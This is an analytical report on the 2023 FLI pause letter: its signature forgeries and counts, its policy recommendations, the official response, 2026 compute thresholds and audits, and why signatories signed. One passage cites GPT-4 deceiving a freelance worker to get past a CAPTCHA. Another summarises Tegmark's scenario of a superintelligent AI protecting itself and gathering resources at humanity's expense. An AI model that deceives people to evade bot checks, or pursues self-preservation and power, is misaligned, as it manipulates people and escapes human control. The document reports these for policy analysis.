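# The Campaign That Followed the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" Letter, April to June 2023

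## The letter and how its signatures were collected, checked and counted

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from new technology, published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" in March 2023. FLI asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Over the next three months FLI gathered and vetted signatures, issued a policy paper called "Policymaking in the Pause", and argued its case in the media. On 30 May 2023 a different non-profit, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), released the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The two organisations ran separate efforts, and the order of the dates alone does not show that one led to the other.

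### FLI, GPT-4 and the text of the letter

FLI was founded in 2014 by a group that included Jaan Tallinn, who also co-founded Skype, and Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at the AI laboratory DeepMind. When the letter came out, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark was FLI's president and another physicist, Anthony Aguirre, was an officer of its board. Elon Musk had given FLI money, including $10 million in 2015, according to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess*. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* first called the Musk Foundation FLI's primary donor, then corrected this to a major donor. Musk also signed the letter, and several early headlines led with his name.

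OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the date on the letter. GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Hendrix (2023) reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* that paying ChatGPT subscribers could use the model in limited form, while developers joined a waiting list.

In its short letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange one quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI said explicitly that it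 did not want to stop AI development in general.

The letter also lists what developers and policymakers should put in place in parallel: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large pools of compute (the computing power used for training), watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, auditing and certification, liability for harm, public funding for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. FLI returned to these proposals in its April policy paper. To justify the timing, FLI cited OpenAI's statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and wrote in the letter, "That point is now."

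The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for power, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but did not specify one. OpenAI had also withheld the details of GPT-4 (Akhil, 2023, *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*), so anyone outside the company would have struggled to say where that threshold fell.

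FLI's staff wrote the letter. They consulted Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner who founded the Mila institute in Montreal; Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI; and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. According to FLI, the other signatories had no part in the drafting and first heard of the letter when they were asked to sign it.

### The false names

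FLI invited some people to sign, and everyone else could sign through a form on the letter's web page. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried*, a paper for an MIT course, that FLI contacted and won over hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before the letter was published. FLI knew who these invited signatories were, but at first it knew only what the others had typed into the form.

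The letter is dated 22 March, but FLI held it under a press embargo for several days, so journalists could see it in advance if they agreed to wait before publishing. Somebody shared it on social media before the embargo ended. By the night of Tuesday 28 March it had over 1,100 signatures, according to Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), and some of them were fake.

Gorrell's *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* gives the closest account of what happened. Before the embargo ended, the names of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates were at the top of the list. Altman's was startling because he appeared to be asking his own company to stop. Gorrell emailed FLI, and Aguirre replied that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out. After the embargo ended, the letter spread on Twitter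 and Altman's name came back. The next day "Ja Rule", the name of an American rapper, seems to have reached the top of the list.

Vice reported other impostors using the names of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and of Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun wrote on Twitter that he did not support the letter, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, which cited The Guardian's coverage. On 29 March, after the false Altman and Gates entries were gone, Hendrix still found one for "John Wick, The Continental, Massage therapist", a film character played by Keanu Reeves.

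At about this point FLI stopped displaying new names. In a notice above the list, which Gorrell reproduced when the count stood at just over 1,100, FLI said it was "still collecting signatures but pausing their appearance on the letter" while vetting caught up. It gave "high demand" as the reason, did not mention forgeries in the notice, and said it had directly verified the signatures near the top. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 March that new signatures were still being vetted.

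In its FAQ, FLI blamed the leak. It said people had "incorrectly and maliciously" added names before it was ready to publish the letter widely, and that it had since improved its process. The leak explains the first Altman signature and the Gates one. It does not explain why Altman's name reappeared or Ja Rule's was added, since both happened after the embargo had ended and Aguirre had said the vetting was tighter. It also does not explain why John Wick was still listed on the 29th. The more likely cause was that the form let names appear on the list before anyone at FLI had checked them.

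Critics sympathetic to the letter said at the time that its organisers should have checked signatures before displaying them. Organisers can hold each name until someone has read it, and can write to well-known signatories before displaying their names, which might delay those names by a day or two. Deleting a forgery afterwards is much less useful, because by then the victim has seen it and denied it in public, as LeCun did. Inexperience cannot explain the omission. *FLI Open Letters*, the Future of Life Institute's index of its past campaigns, lists 34,378 signatories for a letter on autonomous weapons from years earlier, compared with 31,810 for the pause letter.

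Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell privately that some of the names had shocked them, that the list was "basically impossible to vet", and that they "didn't trust any of it". This is only anecdotal evidence that the forgeries discredited the real names, but the reaction is to be expected, and Vice's headline shows that the forgeries became part of the story. The names that made the letter news were quickly corroborated. A Reuters reporter confirmed that Musk and Emad Mostaque, the head of the AI company Stability AI, had signed. Tegmark vouched for Bengio and for the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Bengio spoke for the pause at a press conference that Wednesday.

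Struckman and Kupiec also checked part of the list by accident when they emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory associated with MIT. They sent 143 emails, and 37 people replied as signatories, some with large reservations about the text, so at least some of the early signatures were genuine. The other 106 did not reply, which isn't evidence either way. The most I would conclude from this evidence is that the forgeries damaged trust in the list as a whole but did little to the standing of its best-known real signatories.

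### What "verified" means

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now distinguishes verified signatures from the rest on its site. Under the rules published beside its lists, a signature is verified if FLI has been in direct contact with the person, or if the person has made a public declaration of signing that can be found online. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, in which Bengio's own institute announced that he had signed, is close to the second kind of evidence. Every other published name goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a member of FLI's data vetting team.

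Those checks would have stopped most of what went wrong in March 2023. A human reviewer would presumably question a signature from John Wick or another in Sam Altman's name. But an email check proves only that someone controls a mailbox, which anyone can open under another person's name, and filters catch repeated entries. The checks would not reliably catch a forger who signed as a plausible lecturer or a little-known company director, or a real person who inflated a job title. FLI's figures of over 1,800 CEOs and over 1,500 professors therefore depend largely on how signatories described themselves.

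FLI also invites anyone whose name appears in error to write in, but this helps only people who know they are listed. The rules are undated, so they may not describe how FLI handled its backlog in April 2023. They also do not include the number of verified names on the pause letter.

FLI's claims about verifying signatures varied in strength in the first week. Vice wrote that FLI had confirmed that "all signatories" were independently verified through direct communication. That cannot be literally true, since Vice gave the total as more than 30,000 and FLI had just stopped displaying names because it could not keep up. Vice may have been asking only about the notable people in its article. In its FAQ, FLI made the narrower and more believable claim that the signatories at the top of the list are genuine.

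### The counts

The early press figures probably came from the letter's page. Kahn (2023) reported the total on the morning of 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The campaign's most exact figure is 27,565 signatories, given in a PDF edition of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute generated on 5 May. The PDF lists about 110 prominent signatories, or 0.4% of the total, and none of the known forgeries is among them.

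FLI later settled on a round number of signatures, which appears in its *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) and again in Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024). The sources for 2026 are copies of FLI's own pages and a third-party copy in Longterm Wiki's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*.

| Date | Signatures | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Daily Nous |
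| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Kahn |
| 30 March 2023 | more than 1,200 | Fortune |
| 31 March 2023 | more than 1,800 | Reuters |
| 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Akhil |
| Same week | more than 30,000 | Vice |
| 12 April 2023, revised 19 April | over 20,000 | FLI's policy paper |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | Future of Life Institute, PDF |
| Before late May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| 21 September 2023 | more than 30,000 | Future of Life Institute |
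| 22 March 2024 | more than 30,000 | Aguirre |
| 23 February 2026 | 33,705 | Longterm Wiki |
| May 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, index |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute, letter page |

The figures for 31 March differ by a factor of more than sixteen. After reporting "over 30,000", FLI gave two lower totals, in April and May.

The figures probably differ because some count submissions, meaning every name entered in the form, while others count only the names FLI published after filtering. According to its own notice, FLI was already collecting names without displaying them by the end of March. If the 30,000 were submissions, the published count never exceeded the number submitted, and its rise from 1,800 to over 20,000 to 27,565 would reflect the vetting catching up. The 50,000 that Struckman and Kupiec give for "fewer than two months" after 22 March could also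 be submissions, in which case FLI was showing a little over half of the names it had received.

This is still an inference, though. Akhil and Vice both write only of people who had signed, and Struckman and Kupiec cite the letter for their total without explaining how they got it. Vice may well have taken its number from FLI, so the two reports of 30,000 may not be independent. No FLI document among these sources gives a separate total for submissions. If the inference is right, FLI's "over 30,000" in March 2023 referred to submissions, while its "more than 30,000" that September referred to published names.

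The conflicting 2026 figures need another explanation, because all three come from FLI's public pages. Between February and August the displayed total fell by 1,895, to exactly the number in FLI's index of letters. That index appears to predate its May 2026 copy, since its newest letter dates from February 2024 and FLI's September 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is missing. The counter may sometimes show an old stored value, which would explain the match better than a purge of names that happened to reach the same number. Nothing from FLI confirms this, and the form was still open in August 2026, so neither number is safe to treat as final.

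There is no dated count for June 2023, the last month of the campaign. The published total was probably between 27,565, the early May figure, and the low thirty thousands.

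## "Policymaking in the Pause": the seven recommendations and the official response

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had aimed the letter mainly at AI laboratories. *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), which FLI published on 12 April, is a 14-page brief for governments. It makes seven recommendations, which FLI wanted adopted "regardless of whether the labs will heed our call". Most require new laws or public money, and none requires a pause first.

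### Checks before training and before release

FLI wanted the developer of a large model to pass one check before training it and another before releasing it.

In the check before training, governments would let a developer use large amounts of specialised compute only after it had completed a comprehensive risk assessment. The assessment would cover risks from anything other companies build on the model, and include a detailed plan for minimising risks to individuals, communities and society. Laboratories would also run know-your-customer checks, as banks do. FLI chose to control compute because governments can measure it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because the supply chain for advanced AI is highly centralised.

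Governments would monitor how data centres in their territory use compute, to catch developers who skipped the assessment. They would also regulate the supply of AI chips so that a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) could alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. FLI cited a detailed design for such limits by Yonadav Shavit of Harvard. Cloud providers and bulk suppliers of high-performance components would also have to check their customers. The United States had required export licences for many of these components since 2022, but only for certain destinations, so the rules did little to reveal someone assembling a large cluster inside the country. Some Chinese companies had avoided the controls by renting compute from cloud providers.

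FLI's recommendation makes access depend on the "completion" of a risk assessment and does not mention a regulator approving it. A laboratory that reported alarming results would still have met the condition. FLI presumably expected a national agency to step in at that point.

FLI wanted mandatory independent audits before release for any model that is general-purpose, took a large amount of compute to train, or will be used where it could affect people's rights or wellbeing. Accredited auditors would run the model through a range of benchmarks, including tests for unethical behaviour and potential use as a weapon. The developer could not deploy the model without a certificate. To get one, it would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks, had disclosed any that remained, and had procedures for limiting the harm.

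FLI based this recommendation on the "conformity assessments" that the European Union's draft AI Act required for high-risk systems before deployment and again after any substantial modification. The United States had only a voluntary framework, and FLI complained that it let an organisation "accept" the risks it created for everyone else.

Mandatory certification had the clearest enforcement of the seven proposals, but the tools for it were the least ready. FLI cited MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark for unethical behaviour that researchers had posted only six days before the policy paper came out. FLI did not explain who would accredit the auditors, who would pay them, or how much remaining risk they should tolerate.

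National agencies would connect the two checks. FLI adopted a blueprint that the economist Anton Korinek had published in 2021 at Brookings, a US think tank. Korinek proposed that an agency should have the power to:

- monitor public developments in AI and decide which systems it oversees, for example those above a certain level of compute or those that affect a very large number of people;
- require impact assessments and reports from AI companies, and audit the effects on rights, wellbeing and society (for a biomedical system, auditors would evaluate whether it could create new pathogens);
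- act on the risks that the assessments identify, and prevent abuse of AI systems;
- publish general lessons, so that consumers, workers and other developers know what to look out for.

FLI added that agencies should require records of safety incidents, such as a facial recognition system causing the arrest of an innocent person, and should eventually coordinate through an international body. It did not make clear whether these agencies could halt a training run or withdraw a model, or could only impose fines.

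### The compute gap between GPT-4 and earlier models

FLI illustrated the case for regulating compute with a chart. It estimated that OpenAI had used about 700% more compute to train GPT-4 than Google had used for Minerva, the next closest model (about eight times as much), and 7,000% more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3 in 2020 (71 times as much).

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, lists its estimates in the table *Compute-intensive models*. It puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, Minerva at 2.74 × 10²⁴ and GPT-3 at 3.14 × 10²³. Dividing GPT-4's estimate by each of the other two gives ratios close to FLI's.

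| Comparison | FLI's figure | As a multiple | Epoch AI's central estimate | Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 and Minerva | 700% more | 8 times | 7.7 times | 3 to 16 times |
| GPT-4 and GPT-3 | 7,000% more | 71 times | 67 times | 26 to 140 times |

FLI's arithmetic therefore holds up, but this is not independent confirmation, because FLI took its GPT-4 figure from Ben Cottier, who worked at Epoch. OpenAI has not published the real number, and Epoch marks the estimate as low-precision. FLI also credited Minerva to DeepMind, whereas Epoch lists Google. Minerva was hardly a separate model, because Google made it by training its earlier PaLM model further on mathematical text, which added about 8.5% to PaLM's compute.

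The width of Epoch's range for GPT-4 matters more than these slips. The top, 4.4 × 10²⁵, is more than five times the bottom, 8.2 × 10²⁴, so a regulator who wanted to stop training runs larger than GPT-4's would have needed the power to make OpenAI report the actual figure.

### Liability, leaks, research and labels

The remaining four recommendations deal with what happens after release or with how governments spend money.

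FLI wanted developers of general-purpose AI, and of AI likely to perform critical functions, to be strictly liable for the harm their systems cause, meaning they would pay even if nobody showed they had been careless. It also wanted the law to allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full sum from either the developer or the company that deployed the system, provided the developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised the deployment. FLI argued that blame is otherwise hard to assign, because these systems behave in ways their developers do not fully understand and connect to other services through plug-ins. One of its examples, taken from OpenAI's documentation, was that GPT-4 had deceived a freelance worker into getting it past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep bots out.

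FLI's reasoning about liability is slightly confused. It introduced liability as a financial cost for "failing to exercise necessary diligence", which is a fault-based rule, but then recommended a rule that ignores fault. The larger weakness is that courts would apply the rule only after the harm. A company cannot pay for damage that far exceeds its assets, and FLI did not propose compulsory insurance. Liability works much better for credit scoring or bad medical advice than for the extinction scenarios that FLI also had in mind.

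The recommendation on leaks responded to the leak in early March 2023 of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had shared only with selected users. Meta could not find out who leaked it. FLI wanted governments to require watermarks in AI models. A developer can write identifying information directly into a model's parameters (the numbers it learns in training) or train the model on special trigger data that later reveals where it came from. The developer could then identify the leaker and take legal action, but only if each recipient's copy had a different mark, which FLI did not specify. A mark common to all copies would have shown only that the leaked model was Meta's, which was already known. A watermark also can't recover a model once people have copied it.

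FLI asked for a significant increase in public funding for safety research but named no sum. It contrasted nearly $100 billion of private investment in AI in 2022 with an estimate of about 100 full-time safety researchers worldwide, which it acknowledged was probably a lower bound. The money would go to alignment (making systems act as intended), reliability in unexpected circumstances, and ways of explaining how a model reaches its output. FLI set a numerical target only for national AI laboratories, which advisers in Britain and the United States were proposing. If governments built them, at least 25% of the resources available through them should go to technical safety projects. A legislature could write that share into a budget and check it every year, which makes it one of the easiest proposals to enforce, but it has no effect in a country without such a laboratory.

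In its last recommendation, on AI output, FLI wanted governments to fund research and standards that would let a reasonable person determine whether online content is synthetic or altered. It also wanted every government to pass a "bot-or-not" law, like California's, requiring disclosure when a person is talking to a chatbot. FLI worried, too, about assistants that secretly serve their developers' interests, for instance by favouring one airline when a user asks for a flight. At a minimum, it wanted users to be told of such conflicts of interest alongside the affected output. Ideally, it wanted the law to require AI systems to put the user's interests first.

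FLI set its strictest standard for fiduciaries, people such as lawyers and financial advisers who must legally act in a client's interest. A fiduciary who relies on AI would have to show "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the system will be as loyal and careful as a human, and would otherwise be personally liable for any breach. No one had a test that could prove this about a language model in 2023, so in practice the rule would have left advisers liable for whatever the AI did.

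### What FLI changed after the letter

The letter also lists seven governance measures, but they do not exactly match the recommendations in "Policymaking in the Pause". The letter puts watermarks for synthetic media and watermarks for tracing leaks in one item, while the policy paper splits them into two. The paper also omits the letter's call for "well-resourced institutions" to cope with the economic and political disruption AI will cause, especially to democracy. Its introduction warns that AI could destabilise labour markets and political institutions, but none of its recommendations would help displaced workers, and only the labelling of fake content would help protect elections. The paper does describe its list as "by no means exhaustive".

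FLI also lowered its safety standard. In the letter, it wanted systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt before the pause ended, and it repeated that demand to the laboratories in the paper's introduction. But under the paper's certification rule, an auditor could approve a model with known remaining risks if they were "deemed tolerable". The lower standard is more realistic, since regulators license drugs and aircraft on similar terms, but it is much weaker than the one the signatories had endorsed three weeks earlier.

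The paper does not settle what the pause would have covered. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described its target as experiments that further scale up the most powerful systems, and again gave no compute threshold. FLI conceded that governments might not fully achieve the recommendations within six months. It had been blunter in its FAQ of 31 March, where it wrote that the work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while governments laid the foundations. But if training resumed after six months with only foundations in place, AI systems would start changing again before anyone could regulate them. The argument better supports an open-ended pause, and FLI came close to asking for one when it wrote that laboratories should stop until they had adequate safety protocols.

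### The official response, April to June 2023

Several official bodies cited the letter that spring. According to FLI's FAQ, UNESCO used it at the end of March to press its member states to move faster on its AI ethics principles. In an FLI newsletter covering April, Will Jones reported that twelve members of the European Parliament, "spurred on" by the letter, had called for rules in the AI Act tailored to foundation models (large general models that other developers build on). They also wanted a high-level global summit on AI, more democratic oversight, international cooperation and responsible corporate behaviour. The leaders of three standards organisations, the ISO, the IEC and the ITU, cited the letter when they urged industry and civil society to help write technical standards. Members of the US Senate's Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and expert witnesses discussed it at a hearing on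 AI in defence.

These are FLI's own summaries, and "spurred on" is FLI's judgement about cause. As far as FLI reports, nobody on this list asked for the pause. The standards organisations promoted standards and UNESCO promoted its ethics principles, so they seem to have used the letter as an occasion to promote work already under way. The twelve parliamentarians came closest to taking up FLI's agenda, since they wanted binding rules for the kind of model the letter was about.

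Other events merely coincided with the campaign. The US Commerce Department asked the public for ideas on making AI safer and more open to scrutiny, the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on GPT, and China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI. Jones listed all three as general policy news, not as part of the letter's impact. FLI had good reason to claim credit for them, so the fact that it didn't is decent evidence that it saw no direct link.

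The AI Act had also been under way since 2021. In May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament passed a version that covered general-purpose AI, and the full Parliament voted on the Act in June. In FLI's May newsletter, Jones wrote that the committee text was in line with FLI's 2021 position paper and its more recent recommendations, and did not mention the letter. The twelve members' appeal may have helped to keep foundation models in the text, but Parliament would have voted on the Act without it. The US Senate Judiciary Committee would also have held its May hearing on AI oversight without the letter. Sam Altman testified there alongside Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent supporter of the letter.

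### Compute rules in 2026

FLI gave two reasons for controlling compute. It held that a general-purpose system's capabilities and risks largely track the amount of compute used to train it. It also expected that only the best-resourced developers would be able to afford the most powerful systems, even as algorithms improved.

Evidence from December 2026 weakens the first claim. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic therefore trained far more capable models than GPT-4, more than three years after it, with less than five times Epoch's central estimate of GPT-4's training compute. OpenAI had increased its compute about 67-fold between GPT-3 and GPT-4, in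 under three years. Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain to better algorithms, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

The second claim has held up better. An Nvidia H100 chip peaks at 989 trillion operations a second, and developers typically get around 40% of that in training. At that rate, 10²⁶ operations would keep 25,000 chips busy for almost four months, which a government monitoring data centres could hardly miss. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 2,500 chips for the same time. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its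 strongest ones may well have used more.

Lawmakers have adopted compute thresholds of the kind FLI left undefined. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes how the EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, while the US AI Diffusion Framework used a threshold of 10²⁶. FLI had proposed that developers complete a risk assessment before they could get the chips, and neither threshold requires this.

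The number of models above any fixed threshold is growing quickly, which is a reason to raise the threshold so that regulators can concentrate on the most advanced systems. Epoch AI counted xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, as the first model above 10²⁶, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027. But algorithms are also improving, which is a reason to lower the threshold. McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models and had left an incident at the AI platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most rivals'.

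*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sensibly proposes using compute only as a first filter for deciding which models deserve closer evaluation, updating the threshold over time, and combining it with other measures. Korinek's agency could have done this, because it could set its own threshold and also count the people a system affects. FLI's failure to name a number weakened its plan for a pause more than its plan for regulation.

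OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on a different measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model compresses text before its later training. Laboratories would stop at each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, which is closer to the pause letter than to anything in the policy paper. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but listed drawbacks to relying on loss, including that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code.

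### Outside auditors in 2026

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. FLI proposed something similar, but its version required developers to obtain a certificate before release. The new pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). An earlier US order, from June 2026, set up a voluntary review of the most cyber-capable models before release, but gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for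 Frontier Models*, 2026).

Incident reporting has moved in a similar way. FLI had wanted national agencies to make it mandatory. In October 2026 the White House's AI task force told laboratories to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

Anthropic has offered more than FLI requested in one respect. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. FLI had envisaged a test before release, whereas embedded evaluators could also see what a company does with unreleased models.

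Auditors who see a developer's evidence may not be free to publish it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers advance faster. Such redactions would matter less under FLI's scheme, because an auditor who had seen the evidence could refuse a certificate without publishing any of it. An auditor without that power relies largely on publicity, which redactions weaken.

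## What signatories said in the media and why they had signed

The Future of Life Institute's policy paper opened with quotations from four people who supported a pause for different reasons. Yoshua Bengio wanted time to build better guardrails, discuss them internationally and learn how to audit very large models. Stuart Russell appealed to the industry's own interest, saying that the Chernobyl accident had destroyed lives and also crippled the nuclear business worldwide, and that he did not want the same to happen to AI research. Gary Marcus complained of irresponsible companies, a lack of regulation and "a huge number of unknowns". Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company, was the only one of the four to call the threat existential, and he attributed that judgement to the developers.

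### Tegmark's case

FLI's president, Max Tegmark, put extinction at the centre of his case. Struckman and Kupiec report that in a long interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman in mid-April, he blamed the speed of AI development on "Moloch". The name comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", and Tegmark used it for the competitive pressure that pushes people into outcomes none of them chose. On this account, the head of a laboratory who would like to slow down can't, because a rival would take the lead, and a pause that bound every laboratory at once would solve that problem. FLI wrote in its FAQ that it believed the laboratories would like such a pause, but this was a guess. When Tegmark (2023) made his case in Time on 25 April, in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, neither Sam Altman nor Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had agreed to pause.

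"Don't Look Up" is a 2021 film in which scientists have a workable plan to deflect a comet and almost nobody listens. Tegmark, who turned the comet into an asteroid, matched the excuses in the film with things people say about AI. Underneath the satire is an argument in three steps:

1. Intelligence is information processing, so nothing prevents computers from matching people at most intellectual tasks. AI researchers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI.
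2. One of those tasks is AI research. An AGI could therefore design a better AI, which could design a better one still. As people dropped out of the process, each doubling might take weeks or hours instead of years. The mathematician I. J. Good had described this "intelligence explosion" decades earlier.
3. A system far beyond human ability, with almost any open-ended goal, would want to protect itself and gather resources. People might die out as a side effect, much as they drove the West African black rhino extinct without hating rhinos.

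The speed in step 2 is the weakest part of the argument. One objection is that language models are unlikely to improve themselves quickly. Tegmark replied that an AI could invent a different design, but he did not discuss how long it would take to test one.

He also overstated his main statistic, that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. The Future of Life Institute described the same 2022 survey more carefully in its policy paper, reporting that nearly half of the more than 700 respondents gave at least that chance to human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". People would survive some of those outcomes, and the researchers who responded may not be typical of the field.

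The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle interviewed three other signatories, FLI's co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI ethics specialist Nell Watson and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, about the state of AI, the alignment problem and their reasons for concern. Jones (2023) listed these interviews for FLI's subscribers in *Don't Look Up!* and announced that AI safety had gone mainstream, with coverage in the New York Times, Fox, NBC, The Economist and elsewhere. But Tegmark complained in Time that most of the media still avoided superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human level, and talked about jobs and bias instead.

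### Why early signatories signed

Most of the signatories who answered Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two MIT students, had less dramatic reasons than Tegmark's. The students asked people near the top of the list for a half-hour interview. Those short of time could instead fill in a form with either 20 or 11 questions. The form included statements to rate from one to five, for example that a moratorium was necessary or that it would happen. The students received 37 contributions in all. They spoke to 21 signatories in person, mostly between late April and early May 2023. The interviewees lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

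Struckman and Kupiec found that "almost none" had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. Nobody they spoke to was confident that one was realistic, and Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected it. Many still identified with the idea of a pause. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry who works on neuroethics, thought it wise to let everybody take a breath. But "more than a few" thought a six-month pause unrealistic or even the wrong step. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the letter but "disagreed with almost every line" of it. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole text.

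Few of them seem to have feared for humanity's survival. The students' main sentence on this is ambiguous. "Nor did a large majority" envision the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter, they write, which could mean that most did not or only that those who did fell short of a large majority. Later they write that "a few" shared the letter's existential focus, while many worried far more about problems that already existed. None of the statements on the forms mentioned extinction, so the study didn't count how many signatories feared it. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, was one of the few. He argued that even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind was reason enough not to build powerful AI, and considered anything more powerful than GPT-4 unsafe to develop.

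Nearly all the signatories interviewed worried that developers were releasing models whose workings they could not explain. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, compared this to a civil engineer building a new kind of bridge and letting the public try it out. Most interviewees also raised job losses, and Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, thought that mass unemployment could end in violence. Others mentioned political manipulation, people growing attached to chatbots, scams with cloned voices, military use, and the power of a handful of companies, but very few mentioned the environment.

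The signatories signed mainly to draw attention to the risks of AI. Some also hoped to give developers an excuse for caution, and Reiner believed that companies had slowed down, though he admitted it was impossible to know. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to influence governments because he thought regulators, unlike a thousand signatures, would make a difference. Joe Kwon, who works on making models behave predictably in new situations, said he would be happy if the letter drew public attention to the risks, which it had already done, even if the moratorium failed.

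All of them thought AI needed some regulation, but they disagreed about how much. Vardi, the MIT professor Phillip Isola and an anonymous respondent mentioned controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Rosman wanted to keep the largest models away from the general public. Barto wanted strong rules for industry that left research alone.

The study has serious limits. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for a course, and it had not been peer-reviewed. They heard only from people who chose to reply, and the interviewees read and approved how the students represented them. The sample came from the earliest signatories, many of whom FLI had personally invited, and from people at MIT, so it poorly represents the tens of thousands who signed later. The students also quote Yu-Ting Kuo, a former Microsoft vice-president who had not signed. People with reservations had the most reason to explain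 themselves, which may have made doubts look more common than they were. The study is good evidence that some well-informed people signed a letter they partly rejected, but it gives little indication of how many did.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its FAQ that some signatories did not agree with it "a hundred percent" and said this was OK, since full consensus was impossible. That is a reasonable way to run an open letter, but it means the number of signatures does not show how many people wanted a pause, let alone how many feared extinction.

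### Objections and replies

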